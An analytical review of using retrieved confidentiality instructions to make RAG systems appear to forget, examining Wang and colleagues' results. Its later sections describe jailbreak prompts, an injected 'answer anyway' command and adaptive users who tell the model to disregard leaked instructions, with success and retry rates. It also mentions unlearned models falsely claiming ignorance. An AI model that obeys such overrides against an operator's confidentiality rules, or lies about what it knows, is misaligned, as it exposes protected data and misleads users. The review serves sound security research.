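# Confidentiality instructions in retrieval-augmented systems: how informed users defeat them, and what this means for unlearning by suppression

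## What does it mean to tell a retrieval system to keep something secret?

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Training stores knowledge in the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model a second source of knowledge by searching a collection of documents and adding passages from it to the prompt, the input text the model uses to generate its answer. Companies use RAG so that a general model can answer questions from their own handbooks, contracts or product pages.

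A retrieval system can draw on some information that it should not reveal. One way to withhold this information is to use a confidentiality instruction, which is a plain-language prohibition, such as "keep this secret" or "do not discuss this person", placed where the model will read it. What the instruction protects depends on where the secret is stored, which is easiest to see by following one question through the system.

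### From question to answer

Suppose an employee types into a company assistant: "How much parental leave do I get?" The system has already cut the company's documents into short passages and computed an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together even where they share few words. The retriever, the component that does the searching, computes an embedding for the question too, scores it against every stored one and returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. Hence the name top-*k* retrieval. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the two stages as

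$$R(q,\mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\big(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\big), \qquad y = F(q,\,R(q,\mathcal{D}),\,P)$$

where *E* computes the embeddings, σ is the similarity score, and *F* is the language model, which produces the answer *y* from the question *q*, the retrieved passages and an instruction prompt *P*.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and the basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and scored each chunk by the dot product of its embedding with the question's. During training, the system fetched five or ten chunks per question. The model received the question joined to one chunk at a time, and the system weighted its predictions by the retrieval scores and summed them.

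Systems built on chat models usually combine everything into a single prompt using a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps for the question and the retrieved passages. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed using retrieved instructions to make a model behave as if it had forgotten something, and they give a short template in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. It contains an instruction to answer based on the retrieved item, or to answer the question directly if the retriever found nothing. The question and the item follow, each with a label before it. In most of their experiments, they used GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, to pick the relevant entry instead of comparing embeddings.

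A developer can also add a system prompt. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this as text of the developer's choosing that the system attaches to every user's prompt, often to steer the model away from unwanted output. The paper calls such mechanisms "generally imprecise". A confidentiality instruction can go in the system prompt, where it accompanies every question, or in a stored passage, which the system retrieves only when the question matches it. An operator with a thousand things to protect therefore has good reason to prefer retrieval, since the model then reads only the one or two instructions relevant to the question.

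For the question about parental leave, the model receives a single text containing the system prompt, the template's wording, a few paragraphs of the staff handbook and the employee's question. It uses all of this text to answer.

### Two places where a secret can sit

Suppose the same company's store holds a memo about the planned closure of its Leeds office. Managers want the assistant to take the closure into account when it helps staff plan next year's events, so they leave the memo in the store and attach a line asking the model not to reveal the closure. An employee then asks for a meeting room in Leeds next March. The retriever fetches the memo and the template puts it in the prompt, so the model receives both the secret and the instruction not to reveal it.

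In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term *protected knowledge* for content like the memo, which is in the store and may support an answer, but which the system must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits. They define *disclosure* to include reconstruction as well as release, so an assistant that never mentions the memo but reports that Leeds has no rooms after February may still have disclosed much of the memo's content.

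The other use of a confidentiality instruction is to withhold something the model learned in training. Suppose a novelist finds that a model can recount the whole plot of her book, *The Salt Ledger*, because the book was among its training texts. After she complains, the operator adds a short entry to the store, with a general description of the novel and an instruction not to discuss it. When a reader asks how the story ends, the retriever fetches the entry and the model declines to answer. The ending was never in the store, and it is still in the model's parameters.

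Deleting the stored text has opposite effects in these two cases. Deleting the memo prevents the assistant from leaking the closure, provided the model wasn't trained on that information, but deleting the entry about the novel causes the assistant to reveal the ending again.

Lewis and colleagues already had evidence that a model in a RAG system can still answer from its parameters when retrieval doesn't supply the answer. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with known answers, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy answers from passages would have scored zero. They also gave the language model the opening words "The Sun" without any retrieval, and it completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises*.

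The boundary between the store and the parameters is less firm than the examples suggest. An entry of the second kind has to resemble the questions it is meant to catch, so it includes a description of its target. When the target is a single training record, Wang and colleagues store the record itself beside the instruction. Part or all of the secret is then in both places. Knowledge can also move from one place to the other. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a training method in which one copy of a language model reads retrieved evidence offline, while an added memory module learns to shift a second copy's predictions towards those of the first. Afterwards the system can use what it retrieved without retrieving it again, so an operator who then deletes a document from the store cannot be sure that its contents are gone.

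Even so, most research treats the two problems separately. Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude purely parametric memorisation from their survey. Evidence from the field they cover applies directly to the Leeds memo but only by analogy to the novel.

### Exact, approximate and behavioural unlearning

The entry about *The Salt Ledger* belongs to research on machine unlearning, which tries to undo the effect of chosen training data on a finished model. Researchers define success by imagining a second model trained from scratch on everything except the chosen data, called the forget set.

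Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, put this formally. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set and *R* what remains of *D* without *F*. Training involves chance, so training on *R* could yield any of a range of models, some more probable than others. Write Θ<sub>R</sub> for a model from that range and Θ′ for the model that the unlearning procedure returns. Unlearning is *exact* if

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

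where 𝓛 stands for the probability distribution over possible models. If the two distributions coincide, no test can tell an unlearned model from one that never saw the forget set.

This is impractical for large models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes SISA, a scheme that partitions the training data and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that a deletion requires only partial retraining. SISA offers the exact guarantee, but the survey considers its demands prohibitive for language models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) attributes the difficulty to scale and to non-convexity, which means that training can settle into many different solutions and nobody can calculate which one it would have reached without a given document.

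*Approximate* unlearning relaxes the equality to a bound:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Researchers can measure the distance between the models' parameters or between their behaviour, and they have several measures to choose from. A popular one comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires that no outcome be more than e<sup>ε</sup> times as probable under one distribution as under the other, apart from a small allowance δ. Under every measure, the standard of comparison is the model retrained without the forget set. Bogen and colleagues caution that nearly all the methods with proofs of this kind come from older supervised systems, such as classifiers with a fixed list of possible outputs, and do not carry over directly to models that write free text.

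*Behavioural* unlearning changes what a model says about a target and leaves in place what its parameters encode. In the definition of Wang and colleagues, the unlearned model should behave differently from the original on the target and as before on everything else. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, express the version that works through the prompt as

$$p_u = P_\theta(y \mid x, x_0)$$

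where *x* is the user's question, *x*<sub>0</sub> is the added text, such as a retrieved instruction, and *p<sub>u</sub>* is the resulting distribution over answers *y*. The parameters θ are the same before and after. In the taxonomy of Ren and colleagues this is suppression, in contrast to methods that aim at removal.

Wang and colleagues' definition also differs in what it compares. It compares the model before and after the intervention, whereas the exact and approximate forms compare the model with one never trained on the data. A flat refusal to discuss *The Salt Ledger* satisfies the behavioural definition, but a model that had never seen the book would instead say it did not know the title, or make something up. Wang and colleagues nonetheless class their method as approximate unlearning, while Yoon and colleagues regard interventions of this sort as external filters and would not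 call them unlearning. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) similarly treats success at changing behaviour as separate from success at deleting a trace from the model's state.

Methods that do alter the parameters are not necessarily better in this respect. The best known, gradient ascent, continues training in reverse to make the target text less probable. Ren and colleagues review evidence that it may in practice only suppress that text, since treated models can still produce it under adversarial prompts and further training can bring it back.

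### Why providers want it

People whose personal data was used in training may ask for its erasure under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Rights holders also object to the use of their work, and Ren and colleagues cite the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Providers may themselves want to stop a model from giving out some material, such as instructions for crime. Wang and colleagues add that rules on harmful content differ between regions, so a provider may want one model with several sets of restrictions. Such requests typically come after the model has gone into service, when providers least want to retrain it.

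Retraining would not always help, either. It needs a list of documents to leave out, and as Yoon and colleagues point out, a request to forget Stephen King could refer to his life, his novels, quotations from them or other people's discussion of them. Even a good list doesn't guarantee that the model's outputs will leave out the unwanted material. Bogen and colleagues discuss CommonCanvas, an image generator whose makers trained it without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Personal photographs that happened to show the character remained in the data, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" could still produce an image of him. For someone whose real concern is what the system shows, a method that acts on outputs is therefore useful for more than avoiding the expense of retraining.

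This approach appeals most to those who do not own the model. A firm that builds its assistant on GPT-4o or Google's Gemini sends text to an interface and gets text back. Gradient ascent requires access to the model's parameters, which the firm does not have. Other methods alter the scores the model assigns to each candidate word, but many interfaces do not expose those scores or accept changes to them. The firm does control the text it sends. It can add an entry to its own store for each complaint and remove the entry if the complaint proves unfounded.

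The method is also quick. Wang and colleagues found that processing a request to forget five concepts on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta, took 63 seconds with their method and 4,752 seconds with gradient ascent. These times cover only the set-up. A system that depends on retrieval also has to search its store for each later question, whereas a one-off change to the parameters adds no such step.

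### Who can do what

The *provider* here is whoever operates the RAG system, which may not be the company that trained the model. Wang and colleagues assume that the provider fully controls the store, the retriever and the prompt template, but has no access to the model's parameters. For a concept such as a fictional character, the provider doesn't need to know which training documents mentioned it.

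An *ordinary user* types questions and reads answers. They can submit any text, but they cannot inspect the model's parameters or internal activity, or bypass the retrieval step to question the underlying model directly. Wang and colleagues claim that, given these limits, suppression completely blocks such users from the target knowledge. The claim depends heavily on users being unable to bypass retrieval. If the firm in the example above suppresses *The Salt Ledger* in its own assistant, a reader can still open the model vendor's website and ask there.

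An *adaptive user* has the same text box and no further access, but knows how the protection works and uses that knowledge to write prompts. They may know only the general design, or they may have worked out some of the stored instruction's wording. The general design is public, because Wang and colleagues have published their paper and source code.

The adaptive user considered here has limited powers by the standards of research on RAG security. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues counted, 42 work mainly by planting malicious content in the material the system retrieves from, and others tamper with the retriever. This user can do neither and controls only the wording of the question.

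## How can a retrieved instruction make a model appear to forget?

For an unlearning entry to work, the retriever must find it when a user asks about the target, and the model must then follow it. Wang and colleagues write a separate piece of text for each requirement and join the two. They first posted the scheme in October 2024 and revised the paper in October 2025, and some of their figures changed between the versions. A journal version followed in 2026, and *C²U in RAG* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it under *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*.

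### Writing the entry

Wang and colleagues start from an optimisation problem. Suppose an operator wants a model to appear to have forgotten *N* concepts, *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C<sub>N</sub>*. The store already holds ordinary documents, *BK*, and the operator may add a set of unlearning entries, *UK*. The operator looks for the entries that maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{Verify}\Big(A\big(G(C_i),\ \Gamma(G(C_i);\,UK\cup BK);\ \theta\big)\Big)$$

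*G* turns a concept into a question about it. Γ is the retriever, which searches both sets of documents, and *A* is the model, which answers from the question and the retrieved text. *Verify* checks whether the answer hides the concept. If it returns 1 for yes and 0 for no, the whole expression is the share of concepts that stayed hidden. The operator has no access to the parameters θ, so they can change only the wording of *UK*.

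Wang and colleagues do not try to solve this exactly. The usual techniques for optimising a prompt need access to the model's parameters, which closed models do not give, and they take a great deal of computing even on open ones. A text tuned to one model might also fail on another. Instead, they ask language models to write the entries. Each entry has the form

$$k = P + Q$$

where the plus sign means that one text follows the other. *P*, the retrieval component, describes the target so that the retriever will find the entry. *Q*, the constraint component, is the confidentiality instruction. (The paper exchanges the two letters in one passage, but its table of notation and its algorithm use them in this way.)

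The procedure begins with *Q*. The operator names the target to a helper model, GPT-4o in the experiments, and asks it to write a confidentiality requirement of limited length. The operator then gives the model that has to forget this draft and a prompt about the target. If the reply still relates to the target, the helper writes a new draft, and this continues until the model refuses or the operator reaches a set number of attempts. If every attempt fails, the operator adds the last draft to the store anyway. According to Wang and colleagues, one draft is generally enough.

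For a concept, the model that has to forget it also writes *P*. The operator asks the model to describe the concept from several aspects, five by default, and joins each description to the same *Q*. One concept therefore produces several entries, and a question about a minor character may match one of them even if it resembles none of the others. A model that knows the concept well can write descriptions that match more questions.

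For a training sample, *P* is the sample itself, because no other text could match it more closely. In the paper's example, the store holds a woman's name, home address and email address, followed by a request to keep them secret.

The loop checks only whether the model follows *Q* when *Q* is in the prompt. No step in the algorithm checks whether the retriever will find the finished entry, which depends on how well *P* matches what users will ask.

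### From question to refusal

Suppose an operator has done this for Harry Potter, the main example in the paper. One entry opens by briefly describing the novels and their author, J.K. Rowling. The constraint then prohibits all content related to Harry Potter, including characters, plotlines, locations and magical creatures. Its last sentence gives the instruction "the highest priority".

When a user asks "Who is Harry Potter?", GPT-4o, acting as the retriever, returns this entry. The template combines the question and the entry in one prompt, which instructs the model to base its answer on the entry. The entry contains both a fair answer and an instruction not to give it. Chat models are trained to follow instructions, so the model will usually decline. Wang and colleagues give the example reply "Sorry, I cannot generate the related content due to copyright issues."

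The template matters as much as the entry, because it directs the model to answer from the retrieved item and so makes a passage in a document store work somewhat like an order. When the next user asks about Conan Doyle, the retriever finds no unlearning entry, and the template directs the model to answer as usual. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes such methods as shaping the model's access to information.

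For DALL·E 3, an image generator, Wang and colleagues reworded the constraint so that the system would ignore the target when carrying out the user's request, rather than refuse the request. Pictures that had contained tomatoes or cola then came out without them, even when the request used a synonym. They demonstrated this with only two concepts and gave no success rate.

### The precursor: unlearning by false example

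Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, had already tried to undo the effect of training through the prompt alone, but without an instruction. They designed their method mainly for models that classify text. Suppose such a model has learned from a training record that a customer called Alice has the label "positive". The operator puts Alice's record at the start of the prompt with a different label picked at random, such as "neutral". Two to six other training records follow with their correct labels, then the text to classify. The false label makes the model less confident in what it learned about Alice, while the correct labels keep it from overcorrecting and limit the damage to its other answers.

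The aim is that the model should treat Alice's record just as a model that had never seen it would. Pawelczyk and colleagues test for this with a likelihood ratio, which they call LiRA-Forget:

$$\hat{\Lambda} = \frac{\prod_{(x,y)\in S_f} p_{\mathcal{U}}\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}{\prod_{(x,y)\in S_f} p_{S\setminus S_f}\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}$$

Here *S<sub>f</sub>* is the forget set and ℓ is the model's loss on a record, which grows as the model gives the right label less probability. The numerator is the probability of the observed losses among models that have undergone unlearning, and the denominator is their probability among models trained without the records. If the ratio is close to one, an observer cannot tell which kind of model produced the losses. To estimate the two distributions, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained ten further models on different portions of the data.

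The method left less trace of the forgotten records than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 comparisons on a small model with 1.1 billion parameters. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the observer detected 2.47% of cases without unlearning and 1.40% after the removal of ten records. Both figures allow a 1% rate of false alarms, at which pure guessing would detect 1% of cases. However, the model's accuracy on test questions dropped sharply, from 72.2% to 60.3%.

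Wang and colleagues replace the false examples with a prohibition, which can cover everything to do with Harry Potter, whereas a false label counteracts a single record. Retrieval also removes a limit on the number of deletions. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested up to 20 and considered larger requests infeasible, because every deleted record makes the prompt longer. But their standard of success was stricter. The model's confidence in a record had to match that of a retrained model, and a refusal on copyright grounds would fail that test.

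*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that in-context unlearning measures classification performance rather than what a model knows, and that steering a model towards wrong outputs is not true forgetting.

### Results on ordinary questions

For concepts, Wang and colleagues chose 100 topics from Wikipedia at random. They first asked each model what the topic was, to check that it knew, and then prepared five questions about each topic, 500 in all. For samples, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 2,000 question-answer pairs from Natural Questions, then gave it the opening of a training text and tested whether it would complete it. They did not run the sample test on GPT-4o or Gemini.

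Their main measure is the unlearning success rate (USR), the share of test questions on which GPT-4o, again used as the judge, classifies the target as having stayed hidden. They compared their scheme with gradient ascent, in-context unlearning and µ-unlearning, which adjusts a large model's scores for candidate words by an amount calculated from two small models. The table's figures for these three baselines are from the first version of the paper.

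| Method | GPT-4o, concepts | Gemini, concepts | Llama-2-7b-chat, concepts | Llama-2-7b-chat, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved instruction (2025 revision) | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Retrieved instruction (2024 version) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | not applicable | not applicable | 32.4% | 74.6% |
| µ-unlearning | not applicable | not applicable | 39.0% | 64.1% |
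| In-context unlearning | 5.4% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 21.7% |

A USR of 99.2% on 500 questions means that about four answers gave something away. Users who ask straightforward questions will therefore almost never get past the instruction, and no plausible measurement error would close the gap to the baselines. The gap is slightly smaller in the revised paper, where one baseline reaches 43.4% on concepts, although the text still puts all three below 40%.

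The comparison favours the retrieved instruction, however. The baselines need example texts to unlearn, so GPT-4o wrote five question-answer pairs for each topic, all different from the test questions. Each baseline then had to generalise from five facts about a topic to other facts about it, while the retrieved instruction banned the topic by name. In-context unlearning was also applied to open-ended text, a use that Pawelczyk and colleagues had left as an open question. Gradient ascent did much better on samples, where the baselines received the actual records to be forgotten. The retrieved instruction had an advantage there too, because each test prompt was the opening of a text in the store.

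To test whether the effect depended on exact wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each question. In the first version of the paper, the retrieved instruction still reached 100% on GPT-4o and Gemini and 97.4% on Llama, while µ-unlearning fell from 39.0% to 17.8%. (The revised table includes a figure of 97.1%, which contradicts the claim in the text of more than 97.4%.) A paraphrased question about Harry Potter probably still contains his name, so this tests variation in phrasing more than indirect questions. The test also didn't include deliberate attempts to defeat the instruction, which succeed far more often.

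In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on answers about 25 harmful topics until it gave harmful output on 91.2% of their test questions. Unlearning entries for those topics reduced the rate to 0.8%, compared with 43.2% for gradient ascent.

The scheme also did little harm to the model's other abilities. In the first version, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, was 35.3 before the intervention and 35.3 or 35.4 after it. Gradient ascent reduced it to 28.2 for samples and 26.9 for concepts. The stable score would be expected if the retriever finds no unlearning entry for an exam question, because the model then gets its usual prompt. The score is weaker evidence about questions close to the target. The Harry Potter constraint extends to "any related or derivative content", which could easily lead a model to refuse a question about Rowling's crime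 novels, and a general exam probably contains few such questions.

Set-up is also much faster than for µ-unlearning, taking 63 seconds for five concepts rather than 3,177, although in-context unlearning took only 11. The search delays every later question, and to reduce this delay Ren and colleagues suggest generating an ordinary answer while the search runs. If the search finds nothing, as will happen for most questions, the system sends that answer. Otherwise it discards the answer and generates another with the instruction in the prompt.

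### What each half of the entry contributes

The revised paper includes an ablation, which tests what each part of an entry does by removing it. Wang and colleagues ran Llama-2-7b-chat with entries that contained only *P*, only *Q*, or both. They recorded the USR and the hit rate, which is the share of questions for which the retriever returned the right entry.

| Entry contains | USR, samples | Hit rate, samples | USR, concepts | Hit rate, concepts |
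|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P* only | 4.8% | 99.3% | 5.6% | 97.9% |
| *Q* only | 16.7% | 13.6% | 28.3% | 25.2% |
| *P* and *Q* | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

With *P* alone, the retriever almost always finds the entry, but the model uses it as an ordinary passage about the target, and the average USR is 5.2%. With *Q* alone, the average rises only to 22.5% because, as the hit rates show, the instruction usually doesn't reach the model. This is easy to understand for samples, since a sentence asking the model to keep "this sample" secret has nothing in common with a question about a Nobel laureate. The 25.2% for concepts is more surprising, given that the Harry Potter constraint names its subject. With both parts, the average USR is 99.1%.

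In the rows that include *Q*, the USR stays close to the hit rate, whether that is 13.6% or 99.5%. Llama therefore seems to comply nearly every time it receives the instruction, as long as the user asks an ordinary question. Most of the remaining risk is then that the search fails to retrieve the instruction.

It helps that GPT-4o is an unusually capable retriever. It found the right entry every time in the main experiments. On the same questions, Wang and colleagues found that two established retrieval methods, Self-RAG and Contriever, reached 98.2% and 97.6%. Both failed on questions that did not name the concept. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both methods comparing text rather than meaning, which seems odd for Contriever because it compares embeddings. If a user innocently asked about a boy with a lightning-shaped scar without naming him, retrieval could miss the entry and the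 model could answer in full.

The same pattern appears in RAGFlow, an open-source system that businesses can use to build assistants. Wang and colleagues used a standard ranking model for retrieval and DeepSeek-chat to write the answers. The system retrieved the right entry for 96.2% of questions and reached a USR of 95.3%. If every miss led to an ordinary answer, DeepSeek-chat must have followed the instruction about 99% of the time when it received it. In an LLM-based agent, which carries out tasks as well as conversing, the USR was 93.6%. These results are probably a better guide to what a firm would see than those obtained with GPT-4o as the retriever.

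Duan and colleagues, by contrast, want the search to fail. Their system slightly changes the embedding of each question so that the retriever is less likely to return documents about an unwanted concept. Before the change, 94.7% of questions about the concept returned at least one such document in the first five results, and afterwards 90.5% still did. It is hard to stop a retriever from finding a topic that the user is asking about, which helps a scheme that needs its entries to be found.

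### What the success rate counts

Wang and colleagues give the judge the name of the target, the question, and the model's answers before and after the intervention, and ask for a yes or no on whether the second answer achieves the goal of forgetting. A judge is useful because the paper's other measure, ROUGE-L recall, counts how much of the original answer's wording recurs in the same order in the new one, so it would give a low score to an answer that revealed the whole plot in different words. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that text-matching measures do not accurately capture the quality of unlearning, and uses Gemini 3 Pro as a judge instead. The ROUGE scores in the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper are also suspicious, because they are 0.0 for the retrieved instruction on every model, although even a refusal will often share a word such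 as "the" with the answer it replaces.

Using GPT-4o as the judge is a weakness of these experiments, because it also wrote the constraints, found the entries and rewrote the questions, and in some runs it wrote the answers it was marking. The ablation gives a rough idea of how often the judge reports forgetting without cause. With *P* alone, the prompt contained no instruction to hide anything, yet the USR was about 5%. The scores of 5.4% and 3.0% for in-context unlearning on GPT-4o and Gemini are therefore compatible with no protection at all. An error of five points would make little difference to a result of 99%.

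A more serious problem is that the judge accepts two very different answers as forgetting. The example in its prompt is "Sorry, I do not know", but a refusal also counts as a success. A reader who is told that the assistant cannot discuss *The Salt Ledger* for copyright reasons can infer that the system recognises the book and that somebody has complained. "I do not know" gives no such hint, but it is untrue, because the parameters still hold the plot. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) argues that honesty should be a separate criterion in unlearning, because dishonest behaviour afterwards can create safety risks and erode users' trust. All the unlearning methods it tested on questions about hazardous knowledge fell short in some respect. The USR counts an honest refusal and a false claim of ignorance equally as successes, so it cannot show which of them an operator is getting.

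The USR also depends on the questions asked. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues generally that scores on a forget set establish behavioural forgetting only for the kind of question tested, and are little evidence of whether the information can be accessed in other ways. Five questions per topic, each marked separately, would not reveal what a user could piece together over a long conversation.

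### A membership test on unchanged parameters

The revised paper adds a second kind of evidence, a membership inference test, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Many such tests rely on how probable the model finds the text. The basic quantity in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) is an average of log-probabilities,

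$$s_\theta(x) = \frac{\log p_\theta(x_1) + \log p_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})}{n}$$

where *x* is a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words) and *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Wang and colleagues use a variant called Min-K, which averages only the least probable tokens. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that take the model by surprise, while a text from the training data contains fewer.

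This quantity depends on θ, which the scheme does not change, so no result could show that the parameters had lost anything. If the tester gives the model only the text, the score must be the same before and after. The score can change only if the prompt also includes the retrieved entry, and then the test measures the entry's effect on the model's predictions, which was never in doubt. For a training sample, that effect might even go the wrong way, because the entry contains the sample and a model tends to assign a text higher probability when the text is already in its prompt.

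Min-K may be a poor test in any case. *PrivUn* (2026) applied it to a model trained on the Enron emails. The score was 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards, where 0.5 is chance, so the test failed to detect the training data even while the model still remembered it. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that if nobody could detect the data before unlearning, failing to detect it afterwards is hardly evidence of success.

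Wang and colleagues also report the test for two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini, without explaining how they obtained the token probabilities. According to *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026), tests of this type can't be applied to proprietary models, because their interfaces typically restrict access to the necessary scores. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) notes that GPT-4o disclosed only the probability of the token it predicted. As a workaround, it proposes going through the text one token at a time and entering a fixed low value wherever the model would have predicted something else. That may be adequate for an average over the whole text, but Min-K uses only the least probable tokens, which are the ones whose values the tester would have made up.

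A test that needs only the model's written output would avoid the difficulty. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one, which measures how much the model's continuations of a text overlap with the real continuation. But it found GPT-4o more resistant to such testing than earlier OpenAI models, so a low score for GPT-4o would be weak evidence of forgetting even without an instruction in the prompt.

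## What happens when the user knows how the system works?

When users ask ordinary questions, a retrieved instruction hides its target about 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues also tested it against simulated users trying to get the hidden answer. Some know nothing about the system and use prompts that circulate online. Others know that a retrieved instruction is stopping the model from answering, and have seen some or all of its text. The instruction works fairly well against the prompts found online but poorly against the informed users.

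### Stock jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a model to ignore its rules. Wang and colleagues took three common kinds from other researchers' collection. The oldest and most widespread asks the model to play a character who has no rules. Another uses a special opening that determines how the model behaves afterwards. The most elaborate claims special privileges and demands an answer. Wang and colleagues also tried a basic prompt injection, which adds an explicit command to answer the question. They applied all four attacks to their 500 questions about Wikipedia topics, with GPT-4o as the model that had to forget.

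The USR stayed above 87% for all three kinds of jailbreak, compared with 99.2% without an attack, and the added command made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues describe this as strong resistance. On 500 questions, though, a USR of 87% means 65 revealing answers, compared with four without an attack. A provider might accept a failure rate of about one in eight under attack when hiding the plot of a novel, but probably not when hiding someone's home address.

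Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. One is that a jailbreak can make the prompt so long that the retriever misses the entry. In a retriever that uses embeddings, this could happen because a single embedding represents the whole prompt, and a short question about Harry Potter contributes little to it when surrounded by several hundred words of role-play. The mechanism must have been somewhat different in these experiments, where GPT-4o did the searching. The other explanation is that the retriever finds the entry, but the jailbreak's commands conflict with it and the model sometimes follows them instead.

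The paper does not report how many failures had each cause. An operator would want to know this because a better search would reduce the number of missed entries but would not help when the model receives the instruction and disobeys it.

These jailbreaks target the general rules of chatbots, and nothing in them is specific to retrieval. Tests of unlearning often have this limitation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that the main benchmarks use predefined prompts, whereas an adversary who knows the unlearning procedure can search systematically for conditions under which the knowledge resurfaces. The survey finds no standard benchmark for the most powerful of these adversaries, who also have access to the model itself. Wang and colleagues added an adaptive test only in the 2025 revision of their paper, and it produced the paper's least favourable results.

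### The exposure experiment

Wang and colleagues simulated adaptive users with different levels of exposure, meaning how much of the entry's text the user has learned. At 0%, the user knows the general design but none of the text, and at 100% they know all of the text. The user's prompt tells the model not to follow whatever text has leaked and asks for the answer anyway. The test used Llama-2-7b-chat and covered both training samples and concepts.

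| Exposure of the entry | USR, samples | USR, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, no attack | 100% | 99.8% |
| 0% | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| 20% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| 40% | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 52.7% | 48.3% |
| 80% | 36.3% | 35.1% |
| 100% | 21.5% | 20.2% |

Even when the user has seen none of the entry, the override lowers the USR by 19 points for samples and 16 points for concepts. A user who only suspects that an instruction is there can therefore get an answer to roughly one question in six. A refusal that mentions copyright is enough to raise that suspicion.

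Full exposure lowers the USR by about another 60 points. The model then answers about four questions in five, so most of the protection is gone. A small leak does limited damage, but the USR falls faster as the user learns more of the entry. Going from 0% to 40% exposure lowers it by 14 points for samples and 18 for concepts, while going from 40% to 100% lowers it by 46 points for both. At 60% exposure, the user already has about an even chance of getting each question answered.

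The instruction still has some effect when the user knows all of it. The scores of 21.5% and 20.2% are about 15 points above the 5% that entries without any instruction reached in the ablation. Some of the difference could come from garbled or evasive answers that the judge counted as forgetting, since a long countermand in the prompt may confuse a small model.

The results for samples and concepts are never more than five points apart, although the entries protect very different things. This suggests that the outcome depends mainly on the relative strength of the instruction and the override. The figures for samples are harder to apply, however, because an entry for a training sample contains the sample itself, and a user who had learned the whole entry would already have the secret. High exposure of such an entry is therefore a separate threat only if just the instruction leaks. An entry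 for a concept holds only a general description, so a user who knows all of it still has most of the hidden knowledge left to extract.

### What retries could add

The USR marks each answer separately, but a user who gets a refusal can try again. Suppose a reader wants to know how *The Salt Ledger* ends and has seen none of the entry that hides it. On the results for concepts, an override fails to be blocked 16.5% of the time, which is 100% minus the USR of 83.5%. If every attempt had this chance of success, and no attempt affected another, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

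$$1-(1-0.165)^n$$

This gives a 51% chance of success within four attempts and 84% within ten, which might take a quarter of an hour. For a reader who had the whole entry, the corresponding failure rate is 79.8%, so two attempts would give a 96% chance of success.

Wang and colleagues do not test retries or whether attempts are independent, so these figures are only illustrative. The 16.5% is an average over many questions. If overrides never worked on half of the questions and worked 33% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 16.5%, but ten attempts would succeed for only 49% of questions. If attempts at the same question are independent, variation between questions can only lower the success rate, so 84% is an upper limit for a user who keeps sending the same sort of prompt. A user who learns from each refusal could do better. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment five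 times, which might have shown whether the same questions failed every time, but they report only averages and standard deviations.

Evidence about leaks of hidden prompts suggests that persistence can matter a great deal. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a study in which questioning over several turns raised the average success rate of extracting hidden prompts from 17.7% to 86.2%. The similarity to the 16.5% and 84% above is a coincidence, because the study used older models and measured extraction of the prompt rather than attempts to override it. Follow-up questions also differ from independent attempts, since the model's earlier replies remain in its context and may affect the next one.

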